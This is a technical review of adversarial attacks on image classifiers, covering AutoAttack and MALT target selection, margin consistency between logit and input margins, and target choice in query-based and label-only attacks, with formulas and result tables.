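Croce and Hein built target selection into AutoAttack, the ensemble behind the RobustBench scores. It has four parts:

1. Untargeted Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Targeted Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps on each of nine classes.
3. Targeted FAB, the minimum-norm attack, for 100 steps on each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, with up to 5,000 queries.

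An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unchanged image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the ranking cannot leave out a class that would have worked as a target. The nine targets are a small share of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100 and fewer than 1% of those on ImageNet.

The targeted loss replaces the highest wrong logit with the target's and adjusts the denominator:

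$$\frac{Z_t - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Z_{(3)} + Z_{(4)}\right)}$$

With the original denominator, $Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}$, a target ranked third would give a loss of exactly −1 while the true class ranked first. The gradient would be zero, so the attack could not start. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this.

AutoAttack uses the targeted version of FAB because the original needs too much memory when there are many classes. The targeted version chooses target classes by their logit ranking on the unchanged image instead of finding the nearest boundary at each step. Croce and Hein explain that the target only directs the search, and any misclassification found along the way counts as a success.

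Fixed targets also made the attacks stronger on CIFAR and ImageNet models. Targeted Auto-PGD gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR in 35 of 36 cases, by as much as 12.48 percentage points. Targeted FAB beat untargeted FAB in 29 of the 32 cases where both could run, all of them on CIFAR-10. The targeted attacks had nine runs per image and the untargeted ones had five, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because MultiTargeted had a similar advantage at equal computation. On MNIST the order reversed again, even though the targeted attacks had more runs. Untargeted Auto-PGD was stronger on six of nine models, and untargeted FAB on eight of nine. Square Attack was the strongest attack in the ensemble on MNIST.

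### How MALT ranks the classes

AutoAttack's rule assumes that the classes with the highest logits are the easiest to reach. MALT, which stands for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting, keeps the limit of nine targets but chooses them by the linear distance estimate. Melamed and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Run the model on the unchanged image and take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits as candidates.
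2. Compute each candidate's gradient and divide its logit difference from the current class by the norm of the gradient difference.
3. Rank the candidates by this score and keep the best nine.
4. Run targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on each in turn, for 100 steps, and stop at the first success.

DeepFool and untargeted FAB use the same estimate but recompute it at every step, whereas MALT computes it once, before the attack begins. MALT's ranking therefore has to remain useful as the attack changes the image.

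Anyone who implements the method from the paper has to resolve two details. The printed score is

$$\frac{Z_t(x) - Z_c(x)}{\|\nabla Z_t(x) - \nabla Z_c(x)\|}$$

The current class $c$ has the highest logit, so the numerator is negative for every candidate. The theorem that motivates MALT selects the class that minimises this ratio, which, read literally, is the most distant class. In the earlier example with logits $A = 5$, $B = 4 + 0.5x_1$ and $C = 3 + 4x_2$, B scores −2 and C scores −0.5, so the minimum is B, although C is four times closer. "Smallest" has to mean smallest in absolute value, which is the same as sorting the scores from highest to lowest. The proof in Melamed and colleagues' appendix drops the absolute value on the grounds that the attack makes the difference positive, but that is true only after the attack has succeeded. The theorem also leaves out the constant terms of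 the logits, although the algorithm includes them.

The score also depends on the norm in the denominator. The theorem concerns L2 perturbations, for which the L2 norm of the gradient difference is correct, but the experiments use L-infinity budgets, for which the L1 norm is correct. The paper doesn't specify which norm the score uses or compare the two. Because they can rank classes differently, using L1 might improve the attack without extra computation.

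### Whether networks are linear enough for this

Melamed and colleagues distinguish three scales around an image. A network with the common ReLU activation is exactly linear very close to the image and highly non-linear over long distances. MALT relies on the scale in between, which they call mesoscopic and which is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They hypothesize that the gradient changes little relative to its size over that distance.

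They prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and a single output. The training data must lie in a flat subspace of dimension $\ell$ within the $d$-dimensional input space. Take a point $x$ in the subspace and a change $v$ at right angles to it, with L2 size at most $R$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random starting weights,

$$\big\|\Pi\big(\nabla N(x) - \nabla N(x+v)\big)\big\| \leq 20LR\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{d-\ell}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

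$N$ is the network's output, $m$ is the number of hidden units, $L$ limits how quickly the activation function's slope can change, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace. A companion theorem shows that this part is at least about as large as $\beta$, the activation's smallest slope. The relative change therefore tends to zero as the number of dimensions increases, provided that $R$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d-\ell}$ and the hidden layer is wide enough.

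The proof works because training on data in the subspace changes the first-layer weights only along the subspace. At right angles to it, the weights keep their random starting values, and the many small changes in slope largely cancel.

This setting differs considerably from the networks that MALT attacks. The theorem covers a network with only one output, so it cannot directly establish that a ranking of several target classes stays the same during the attack. Adversarial training also uses perturbed images, which would generally lie outside the subspace and change the weights that the proof needs to stay random. If the budget per colour value is fixed, $R$ can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, which is too fast for the theorem. For a picture with 3,072 colour values and a budget of 8/255, $R$ can reach 1.74. With $L = 1$, $\ell = 50$, $m = 3{,}072$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound on the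 gradient's change is then about 2.3, but the gradient's guaranteed size is only about $0.96\beta$. For a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose smallest slope is below 1, the bound would allow the gradient to change completely.

The measurements are more relevant. For every test image, Melamed and colleagues moved in 100 equal steps to the edge of the L-infinity budget and recorded the relative change in the gradient,

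$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla N(x) - \nabla N(x+v)\|}{\|\nabla N(x)\|}$$

The experiments used robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks and moved inputs either in a random direction or along the gradient. In random directions, $\alpha$ stayed very small. Along the gradient, which is closer to what an attack does, each step changed the gradient only slightly, but the changes added up, and $\alpha$ was larger and varied more between images.

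The average $\alpha$ along the gradient was nearly the same for the two networks, although the ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many colour values. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity because $\alpha$ did not increase with dimension. But their definition requires $\alpha$ to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, and two networks with different architectures and budgets cannot show how $\alpha$ changes with dimension.

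The MALT paper also compares the logits along the path to an adversarial example with straight-line predictions made at the original image. The two closely resembled each other in the plotted examples. One image that AutoAttack had failed to break was less linear, and the paper conjectures that hard images are less linear in general. If so, MALT's linearity assumption is weakest on the images where a better choice of target could lower robust accuracy. However, the ranking does not need accurate distances, because it only has to place one reachable class among the first nine.

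### What the new ranking gains

On two ImageNet photographs that survived AutoAttack, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. An evaluator trying classes in logit order would need about 10,400 passes to get to the 52nd, more than AutoAttack uses in total. Targeting only the classes with the highest logits can therefore miss reachable classes that rank much lower.

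Such cases were rare. The table gives robust accuracy on 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and on 5,000 ImageNet test images with a budget of 4/255. The letters distinguish models that share an architecture.

| Dataset | Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Additional images broken | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, A | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.36 |
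| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, B | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, A | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, B | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.42 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.18 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.22 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L with modified input layers | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.86 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.02 |
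| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B with modified input layers | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.00 |

With its new ranking of target classes, MALT broke 22 more images than AutoAttack in total across all nine models. Melamed and colleagues also report that it broke every image that AutoAttack broke.

The CIFAR-100 comparison is slightly uneven. Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each model and kept the best result, because Auto-PGD's random starts cause small variations. They took the AutoAttack scores from the RobustBench website. This alone could produce a difference of a few images. To guard against this, they say they counted only images for which MALT's target was outside the top nine logits. On ImageNet, they ran both attacks themselves with the same software.

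MALT differs from AutoAttack in both the order of its targets and the number of attacks. A further test on Swin-L isolates the effect of the ranking by running the same targeted Auto-PGD in logit order.

| Attack on Swin-L | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine targets in MALT order, Auto-PGD with DLR | 59.84% |
| Full AutoAttack | 59.90% |
| Nine targets in logit order, Auto-PGD with DLR | 59.94% |
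| Nine targets in MALT order, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 60.52% |
| Nine targets in MALT order, targeted FAB | 60.64% |

Swin-L classifies 79.18% of unaltered images correctly, so Auto-PGD broke 967 images with MALT's targets and 962 with the logit-ranked ones, about 99.5% as many. MALT's order therefore broke five more images, while AutoAttack's other three attacks together added only two. This does not mean that the classes with the highest logits need the smallest perturbations, because reaching any class within the budget counts as a success, and with nine attempts the ranking can be quite inaccurate and still succeed.

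The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of targets. Replacing DLR with cross-entropy led to successful attacks on 34 fewer images, and replacing Auto-PGD with targeted FAB led to 40 fewer.

MALT's ranking put successful targets earlier than logit order did, with more of its successes coming from the first class tried, so it wasted fewer attacks on images that are not robust. Robust accuracy stayed at 59.84% when MALT scored all the ImageNet classes instead of the top 100, so using the logits to narrow 999 candidates to 100 appears safe, at least on this model. Neither result shows how well the score orders classes by the smallest perturbation needed to reach them, because Melamed and colleagues measured success at a fixed budget and did not search for that minimum.

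### Where the fivefold speed-up comes from

Melamed and colleagues count the passes that each method needs for an image that survives every attack:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted Auto-PGD | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB, nine targets | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
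| AutoAttack, all four | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |
| MALT | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

MALT takes about a fifth as many passes as AutoAttack because it drops three of AutoAttack's four attacks. It keeps targeted Auto-PGD, which takes 1,800 passes, and adds 100 gradient calculations to rank the classes. Ranking them by logit instead would save slightly more, but would miss two images on Swin-L that AutoAttack breaks. With MALT's ranking, the shorter evaluation loses nothing compared with AutoAttack on the nine models tested. The measured speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because more images fail early and never reach AutoAttack's slower parts.

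Whether the other attacks are needed depends on the defence. In Croce and Hein's original AutoAttack results, on 24 of 37 CIFAR and ImageNet models, the full ensemble lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points compared with targeted Auto-PGD alone. On several unusual defences, the reduction was one to four points. The largest reduction, nearly 14 points, was on a CIFAR-10 defence whose outputs jump as the input changes, which makes gradients a poor guide. Targeted Auto-PGD left it with 32.34% robust accuracy, Square Attack with 20.44%, and the ensemble with 18.50%. Targeted FAB failed on every correctly classified image.

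MALT uses gradients both to choose its targets and to attack them, so a defence that hides its gradients could defeat both stages. All the models in its tests came from near the top of RobustBench, which screens out most such defences. For adversarially trained models like these, MALT looks like a good replacement for AutoAttack. For a new defence that may hide its gradients, an evaluator should still run Square Attack or a similar attack.

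### Cheaper evaluations since MALT

Logit-ranked targets remain in use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) measures robustness with the standard four-part AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images per model.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computation in other ways. It leaves out FAB because that attack is much less effective than the others. It also uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. This is five times the difference that target order made on Swin-L, so an evaluator with limited computation may lose more by shortening each attack than by choosing targets from the logits.

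The probability margin attack by Xie and colleagues does not target a fixed list of classes. They built two less compute-intensive ensembles around it and used these to evaluate adversarially trained ImageNet models on CC1M, a new collection of a million images. For that many images, MALT's 1,900 passes per image would total as many as 1.9 billion passes per model.

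## Measurements of the logit margin against the distance to the boundary

Melamed and colleagues measured success within a budget, while other researchers measured the distance from each image to the nearest decision boundary and checked how closely that distance follows the logit margin.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if, for any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

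$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \leq d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \leq d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ the logit margin. In such a model, the image with the smaller logit margin is always the one closer to a boundary. This would spare an evaluator from having to attack every image.

They prove that identifying vulnerable images perfectly from the logit margin requires margin consistency. An image is vulnerable if its input margin is at most $\varepsilon$. In a margin-consistent model, the vulnerable images in any finite set are those with a logit margin at or below some threshold $\lambda$. We can set $\lambda$ to the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin.

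Conversely, if even one pair of images has a different order by logit margin than by input margin, no logit-margin threshold is perfect for some $\varepsilon$. Suppose one image has an input margin of 0.03 and a logit margin of 1, and another has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.025$, only the second is vulnerable, but any threshold high enough to include it also includes the first.

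Real models have the property only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues used the Kendall rank correlation to measure how closely they have it. This correlation is the share of image pairs that are in the same order under both margins minus the share that are in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order.

They tested 32 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, most of them from RobustBench, and estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images with untargeted FAB. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an input margin above 8/255 with AutoAttack's robust accuracy. The two differed by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, so the estimates seem sound near 8/255. They later added models trained for L2 robustness and ImageNet models, testing each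 ImageNet model on 1,000 images.

In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. The last column gives the share of robust images that a threshold wrongly flags when it detects 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Models and budget | Number | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255, all but two | 17 | 0.68–0.82 | 93–98% | 13–33% |
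| CIFAR-10, trained with MMA | 1 | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DyART | 1 | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 13 | 0.74–0.85 | 94–98% | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 10 | 0.66–0.80 | 96–99% | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 5 | 0.63–0.78 | 91–96% | 25–36% |

For most robust models, the logit margin is a good guide to which images are vulnerable, although it also flags a fair number that aren't. The threshold differs between models. On CIFAR-10, the threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0, so a margin of 5 would be above it on some models and below it on others. An evaluator therefore has to attack some images on each model to set the threshold. On the models where the margin correlated strongly with the distance to the boundary, 500 images were enough to estimate robust accuracy on the full test set quite accurately.

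### From the last layer to the pixels

The last layer of these networks is linear in the features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. The distance formula for linear classifiers therefore holds exactly in feature space, where the gradient of class $t$'s logit is the last layer's weight vector $w_t$. If all these vectors are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary in that space.

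This assumption is only roughly true, but the error makes little difference here. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact feature-space distance on 26 of the models, the Kendall correlation changed by at most 0.04.

Equal distances in the last layer do not imply equal steepness in the pixels. If the matrix $J(x)$ records how fast each feature changes with each pixel, the gradient difference for target $t$ is

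$$v_t = J(x)^{\top}(w_t - w_c)$$

Suppose the last layer has two features, and the weight vectors of two target classes differ from the current class's by (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first feature changes eight times as fast as the second when the pixels change, the logit gap to the first target can close eight times as fast, even though both targets' weight vectors are equally far from the current class's.

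Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the earlier layers preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In line with this, input margins correlated with the feature-space distance between each image and its adversarial example, and this distance correlated with the logit margin.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee the property, because it limits how large a logit margin can be for a given input margin but not how small. With a limit of 10 logit units per unit of distance, an image with an input margin of 0.1 could have a logit margin of 0.9, and one with an input margin of 0.2 could have a logit margin of 0.5. Both are within the limit, but the image closer to the boundary has the larger logit margin. Like Hein and Andriushchenko, *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision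 Models* (2026) uses a local Lipschitz constant, which can differ from image to image.

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which measure how well features and logits align. Some alignment is expected because the last layer is linear, and it is weak evidence about distances in pixels.

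### What the two exceptions have in common

MMA and DyART, the training methods behind the two weak correlations, are both designed to enlarge input margins directly, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) classes both as margin maximisation. Such training might push a boundary away from an image without widening the logit gap in proportion, which would weaken the correlation between the two margins. A training method designed to reduce excessive margins produced the highest correlation among the L2 models and tied for the highest on CIFAR-100, which gives this explanation some support.

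The evidence is limited, however. An MMA model trained for L2 had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest in its group but close to the next at 0.69. DyART also uses FAB during training to find the nearest boundary points, so FAB's distance estimates for that model could be unusual. Low robustness isn't the cause, because the DyART model had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models in the main test, and the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy in general.

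The features of both models still contained information about the distance to the boundary that the logit margin did not capture. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict input margins from the features, using 5,000 training images. Its predictions correlated more strongly with the input margins than the logit margins did, at 0.57 compared with 0.28 for the MMA model and 0.62 compared with 0.43 for the DyART model.

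### Networks without adversarial training

Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary networks because nearly every image is vulnerable in them, so the input margin does not single out fragile cases. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) did study such networks in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They tracked the distance to the boundary during training by running DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen images after each pass through the training data.

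On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average distance to the boundary jumped after the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy rose. It kept falling while test error was still improving, which is evidence against overfitting as the explanation. With the same architecture, the distance fell much less when half of each training batch was replaced with adversarial examples, and on MNIST it even rose slightly.

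During ordinary training, the average logit margin probably grew while the average distance to the boundary in pixel space shrank. Mickisch and colleagues did not track the logits, but the usual training loss depends only on the logit gaps and keeps falling as they widen, so networks tend to become more confident over time. Within each stage of training, images could still have the same order by logit margin as by distance, so this does not contradict margin consistency. However, a larger average logit margin is not a sign of a more robust network.

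The measured fall is unlikely to be an artefact of DeepFool, because the version Mickisch and colleagues describe linearises probabilities. This tends to overstate distances on confident networks, which would hide a fall. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes an extreme case in which networks were trained far beyond the best test loss. For points far from the boundary, the loss gradient often came out as exactly zero, which would make it useless for ranking targets.

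Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, found the same on a conventionally trained ResNet-18, with median L-infinity distances of about 0.23/255 for correctly classified images and 0.04/255 for misclassified ones. On many benchmarks, their distance estimate identified misclassified images better than the highest softmax probability did. Confidence and estimated distance must therefore rank some images differently on ordinary networks, since two scores that ranked all images identically would perform equally well.

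Confidence can be misleading once an attacker has changed the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried to distinguish clean images from images attacked with PGD at a budget of 2/255. Using low confidence as a sign of attack gave an AUROC of 0.37, below the 0.5 of random guessing, because attacked images tended to receive higher confidence than clean ones. A successfully attacked image is at most 2/255 from one that the model labels differently, so it can have a large logit margin despite a very small input margin.

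Ngnawé and colleagues found the opposite with FAB, a minimum-norm attack: nearly all of its adversarial examples had logit margins well below the detection threshold. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) argues that a limited perturbation budget must also keep the logit margin of any adversarial example small. But how small depends on the Lipschitz constant, and a steep network can have a large logit margin even a short distance from the boundary.

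Confidence did much better without an attacker. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to images, such as small rotations and JPEG compression, and measured how far the logits moved. Among clean images with similar logit margins, this movement barely helped identify the misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 0.515.

### Ranking images is different from ranking target classes

Margin consistency concerns the order of images, whereas an attacker choosing a target has one image and needs the order of its classes. Even a perfect correlation between images does not make the runner-up the cheapest target. Take a linear classifier with two inputs and logits $A = 0$, $B = -0.5x_1$ and $C = -2x_2$, and consider three images in class A:

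| Image | Gap to B | L2 cost of B | Gap to C | L2 cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (6, 3) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The logit margins and the input margins are both 1, 2 and 3, so their Kendall correlation is 1. Yet B is the runner-up every time and needs twice as large a perturbation as C. Conversely, in a linear model where all the gaps on an image close at the same rate, the runner-up always needs the smallest perturbation, but the correlation across images may be low if that rate differs between images. The weak correlations for MMA and DyART therefore don't show that the runner-up is a bad target on those models.

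A high correlation is still weak evidence in favour of logit-ranked targets, because different images have different runner-up classes. If some classes were generally much steeper than others, many pairs of images would probably end up in the wrong order. A direct test would run a targeted minimum-norm attack on every class for each image, then compare the order of the perturbation sizes with the order of the logit gaps. Ngnawé and colleagues' untargeted attacks give only one distance per image.

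Adversarial training also changes which classes are nearby. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest adversarial change to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther away and made them flatter, which should make the linear distance estimate more accurate. For eight of the ten original classes, the wrong classes found in these directions also became more evenly mixed and less tied to similarity of meaning. Since the distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next, several targets may need perturbations of nearly equal size, and a small error could change which one ranks first.

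### Perturbation size and recovery by target rank

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* compares target classes, but only as averages. The study tests a way to recover the original label of an adversarial example. The defender attacks the example again, accepting any change of label, and takes the new label as the answer. The table shows the average L2 size of the initial change from Carlini and Wagner's attack, then the share of original labels recovered by a re-attack based on the fast gradient sign method.

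| Dataset | Second-ranked target | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.42 / 99.3% | 1.65 / 98.2% | 1.81 / 96.1% | 1.99 / 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.161 / 99.7% | 0.211 / 94.5% | 0.242 / 91.5% | 0.268 / 87.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.160 / 97.2% | 0.186 / 89.1% | 0.190 / 84.9% | 0.201 / 83.3% |

Lower-ranked targets needed larger changes on average, and the original label was harder to recover. The fifth-ranked class needed a change 66% larger than the second-ranked class did on CIFAR-10, but only 26% larger on ImageNet, where the fifth of 1,000 classes is still near the top.

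The quality of the attack also affects the measurements. When the fast gradient sign method made the initial change on CIFAR-10, the average size of that change rose from 1.06 for the second-ranked class to 6.08 for the third, and recovery fell from 95.7% to 27.0%. The method moves in a straight line, so much of the increase in size is probably due to an inefficient route.

Recovering the original label can fail when the target's region doesn't touch the original one. Suppose a model has a single input $x$, which starts at 0, and three classes with logits $A = 0$, $B = -1 + x$ and $C = -3 + 2x$. The model outputs A up to 1, B from 1 to 2, and C beyond 2. An attack targeting C ends just past 2, where the nearest other region is B's, so the defender recovers B instead of A.

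In other cases the regions do touch, but the re-attack moves toward a different neighbouring region. The study illustrates both kinds of failure with t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions. Paiton and colleagues caution that such projections distort distances and can place distant points together. The pictures make both explanations plausible, but they can't show how often two class regions fail to touch.

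## Choosing a target when the model can only be queried or imitated

The linear distance estimate requires a logit gap and the gradients of two logits. An attacker who can only query a model, but sees its probabilities, can get the gap from one query by taking logarithms. Measuring the gradients one colour value at a time on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 queries, although the same queries would serve all the classes. Many query attacks are limited to 10,000 queries or fewer, so attackers choose targets from the output ranking instead. If the model returns only a label, they don't have the ranking either, and they start from a picture of the target class or attack a substitute model.

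### Drift between classes

Some query attacks only try to make the true class less probable, so they don't control which wrong class becomes more probable. SimBA adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time and keeps the change if the true class becomes less probable. Square Attack, when it uses cross-entropy, does the same with random square patches.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 60%, dog and frog have 20% each, and every successful change moves 10 points from the true class to one of the others. If the first change raises dog and the second raises frog, the probabilities become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the label is unchanged. If both raise dog, dog ties with the true class at 40%. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, published in May 2026, Florent Tariolle and Florian Yger call this switching between classes "class drift" and argue that it wastes queries on classes that the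 attack later abandons.

Their remedy is to run the untargeted attack for a few steps, then attack only the leading wrong class until the label changes or the budget runs out. In the main experiment, the attack switched to this fixed target after the same class had led for a set number of accepted steps, 8 to 15 depending on the attack. Switching after a fixed number of steps worked equally well, and any number from 5 to 500 gave statistically indistinguishable results.

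Tariolle and Yger ran three attacks against five ordinary ImageNet models, using 100 photographs and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The third attack, Bandits, estimates gradients from its queries. They ran each attack untargeted, with the switch, and with an "oracle" target, for a total of 4,500 runs. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Target | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
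|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | None | 77 | 85 | 84 | 43 | 46 |
| SimBA | Switch | 78 | 90 | 85 | 70 | 52 |
| SimBA | Oracle | 78 | 93 | 89 | 70 | 51 |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | Switch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | Oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Bandits | None | 47 | 37 | 49 | 25 | 28 |
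| Bandits | Switch | 46 | 35 | 41 | 24 | 24 |
| Bandits | Oracle | 47 | 33 | 43 | 25 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from ResNet-50, where SimBA's success rate rose by 27 points and Square Attack's by 13. Repeating the ResNet-50 runs with five random seeds confirmed both gains. Square Attack already succeeded every time on the other four models, so the switch could only save queries there. If a failed run counts as the full budget, the switch cut Square Attack's average over all five models from 1,076 steps to 759, but SimBA's only from 5,426 to 5,164. Bandits gained nothing. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to its gradient estimates, which already give it a sense of direction.

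### What the switch adds to the runner-up

Committing to a class helps only if the class is well chosen. When Tariolle and Yger gave the attacks a random target on ResNet-50, success fell far below the untargeted rates, to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack. With 1,000 classes, a random target nearly always starts with a very low score.

Targeting the runner-up on the unchanged image worked almost as well as targeting the class found by the switch. In a separate comparison on ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 79% of images with the runner-up and 80% with the switch, and Square Attack succeeded on 96% with either. SimBA switched to the runner-up in every run, so its similar results are unsurprising. Square Attack's patches disturb the ranking more, and it chose the runner-up in only 64% of runs. Five exploratory steps raised its success rate to 99%, but that is a difference of only three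 images. An attacker who can see the probabilities could therefore skip the exploration and target the runner-up with little loss of success.

The margin loss, which re-selects the leading wrong class at every step, makes the switch unnecessary. In a test on ResNet-50 with a budget of 15,000 steps, Square Attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy, 98.0% with cross-entropy and the switch, and 98.7% with the margin loss alone. Adding the switch to the margin loss made no difference. Tariolle and Yger defend their method by arguing that the margin loss needs logits at every step, while the switch needs the class ranking only once. But the gaps between logits can be computed from the probabilities, so anyone who can run these attacks can also compute the margin loss. The margin loss might also work for SimBA, though they tested it only with Square Attack.

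The oracle targets the class that an untargeted run with the same random seed ended in. This is a much weaker benchmark than the best possible target, since, as Tariolle and Yger acknowledge, another target might offer a shorter path. For Bandits on VGG-16, the oracle did worse than no target at all. Matching the oracle therefore shows that the switch finds a workable class, but not that this class needs the smallest perturbation.

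They also measured the cosine similarity between SimBA's perturbations and those produced by attacking the oracle class. It averaged 0.17 without the switch and 0.87 with it, where 1 means identical directions. Much of this agreement is expected, since two attacks on the same class with the same set of patterns should produce similar changes.

On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, target choice made no significant difference. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of 50 images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or failed after the whole budget on nearly all images, which left only 9 or 10 on which a better direction could have saved much. With only 50 images, a gain of a few percentage points could easily go undetected. The oracle also comes from the same kind of search as the untargeted attack, so its failures don't rule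 out that the attack could have reached some lower-ranked class. MALT found such classes for two photographs by using gradients.

### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who sees only the top label gets no sign of progress until that label changes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) outlines the usual untargeted attack under this limit, in which the attacker picks an initial direction, finds the decision boundary along it by binary search, and then refines the direction to shrink the perturbation. Reaching one chosen class this way is much harder. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) explains that few directions lead to the target's region, especially when there are many classes.

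Most targeted attacks of this kind therefore work backwards. They start from a picture that the model already assigns to the target class and move it towards the original image without losing the target label. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, describe one version, qFool:

1. Draw a straight line from the original image to the target-class picture, and search along it for the point where the target label begins.
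2. Add many small random changes $\eta_i$ to that point and query each result. Let $z_i$ be $+1$ if the model outputs the target and $-1$ if it does not.
3. Estimate the direction that leads straight into the target's region as

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i z_i \eta_i}{\left\|\sum_i z_i \eta_i\right\|_2}$$

4. Step slightly in that direction, search along the line back to the original for a closer boundary point, and repeat.

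The third step works because, near a flat boundary, the parts of the random changes that run along the boundary cancel out. It recovers a gradient's direction but not its size or the logit gap, so it can't provide the linear distance estimate for classes the attack hasn't reached.

The attacker now has to choose a starting picture as well as a class, and picking one close to the original in pixels may not help. Liu and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a school bus, with three target classes and three starting pictures for each. After about 100,000 queries, the final distance showed no positive correlation with the starting distance. The closest and farthest of the nine pictures, both golden retrievers, ended with nearly equal mean squared changes of 0.000309 and 0.000308. A third retriever, at an intermediate distance, ended at 0.000707.

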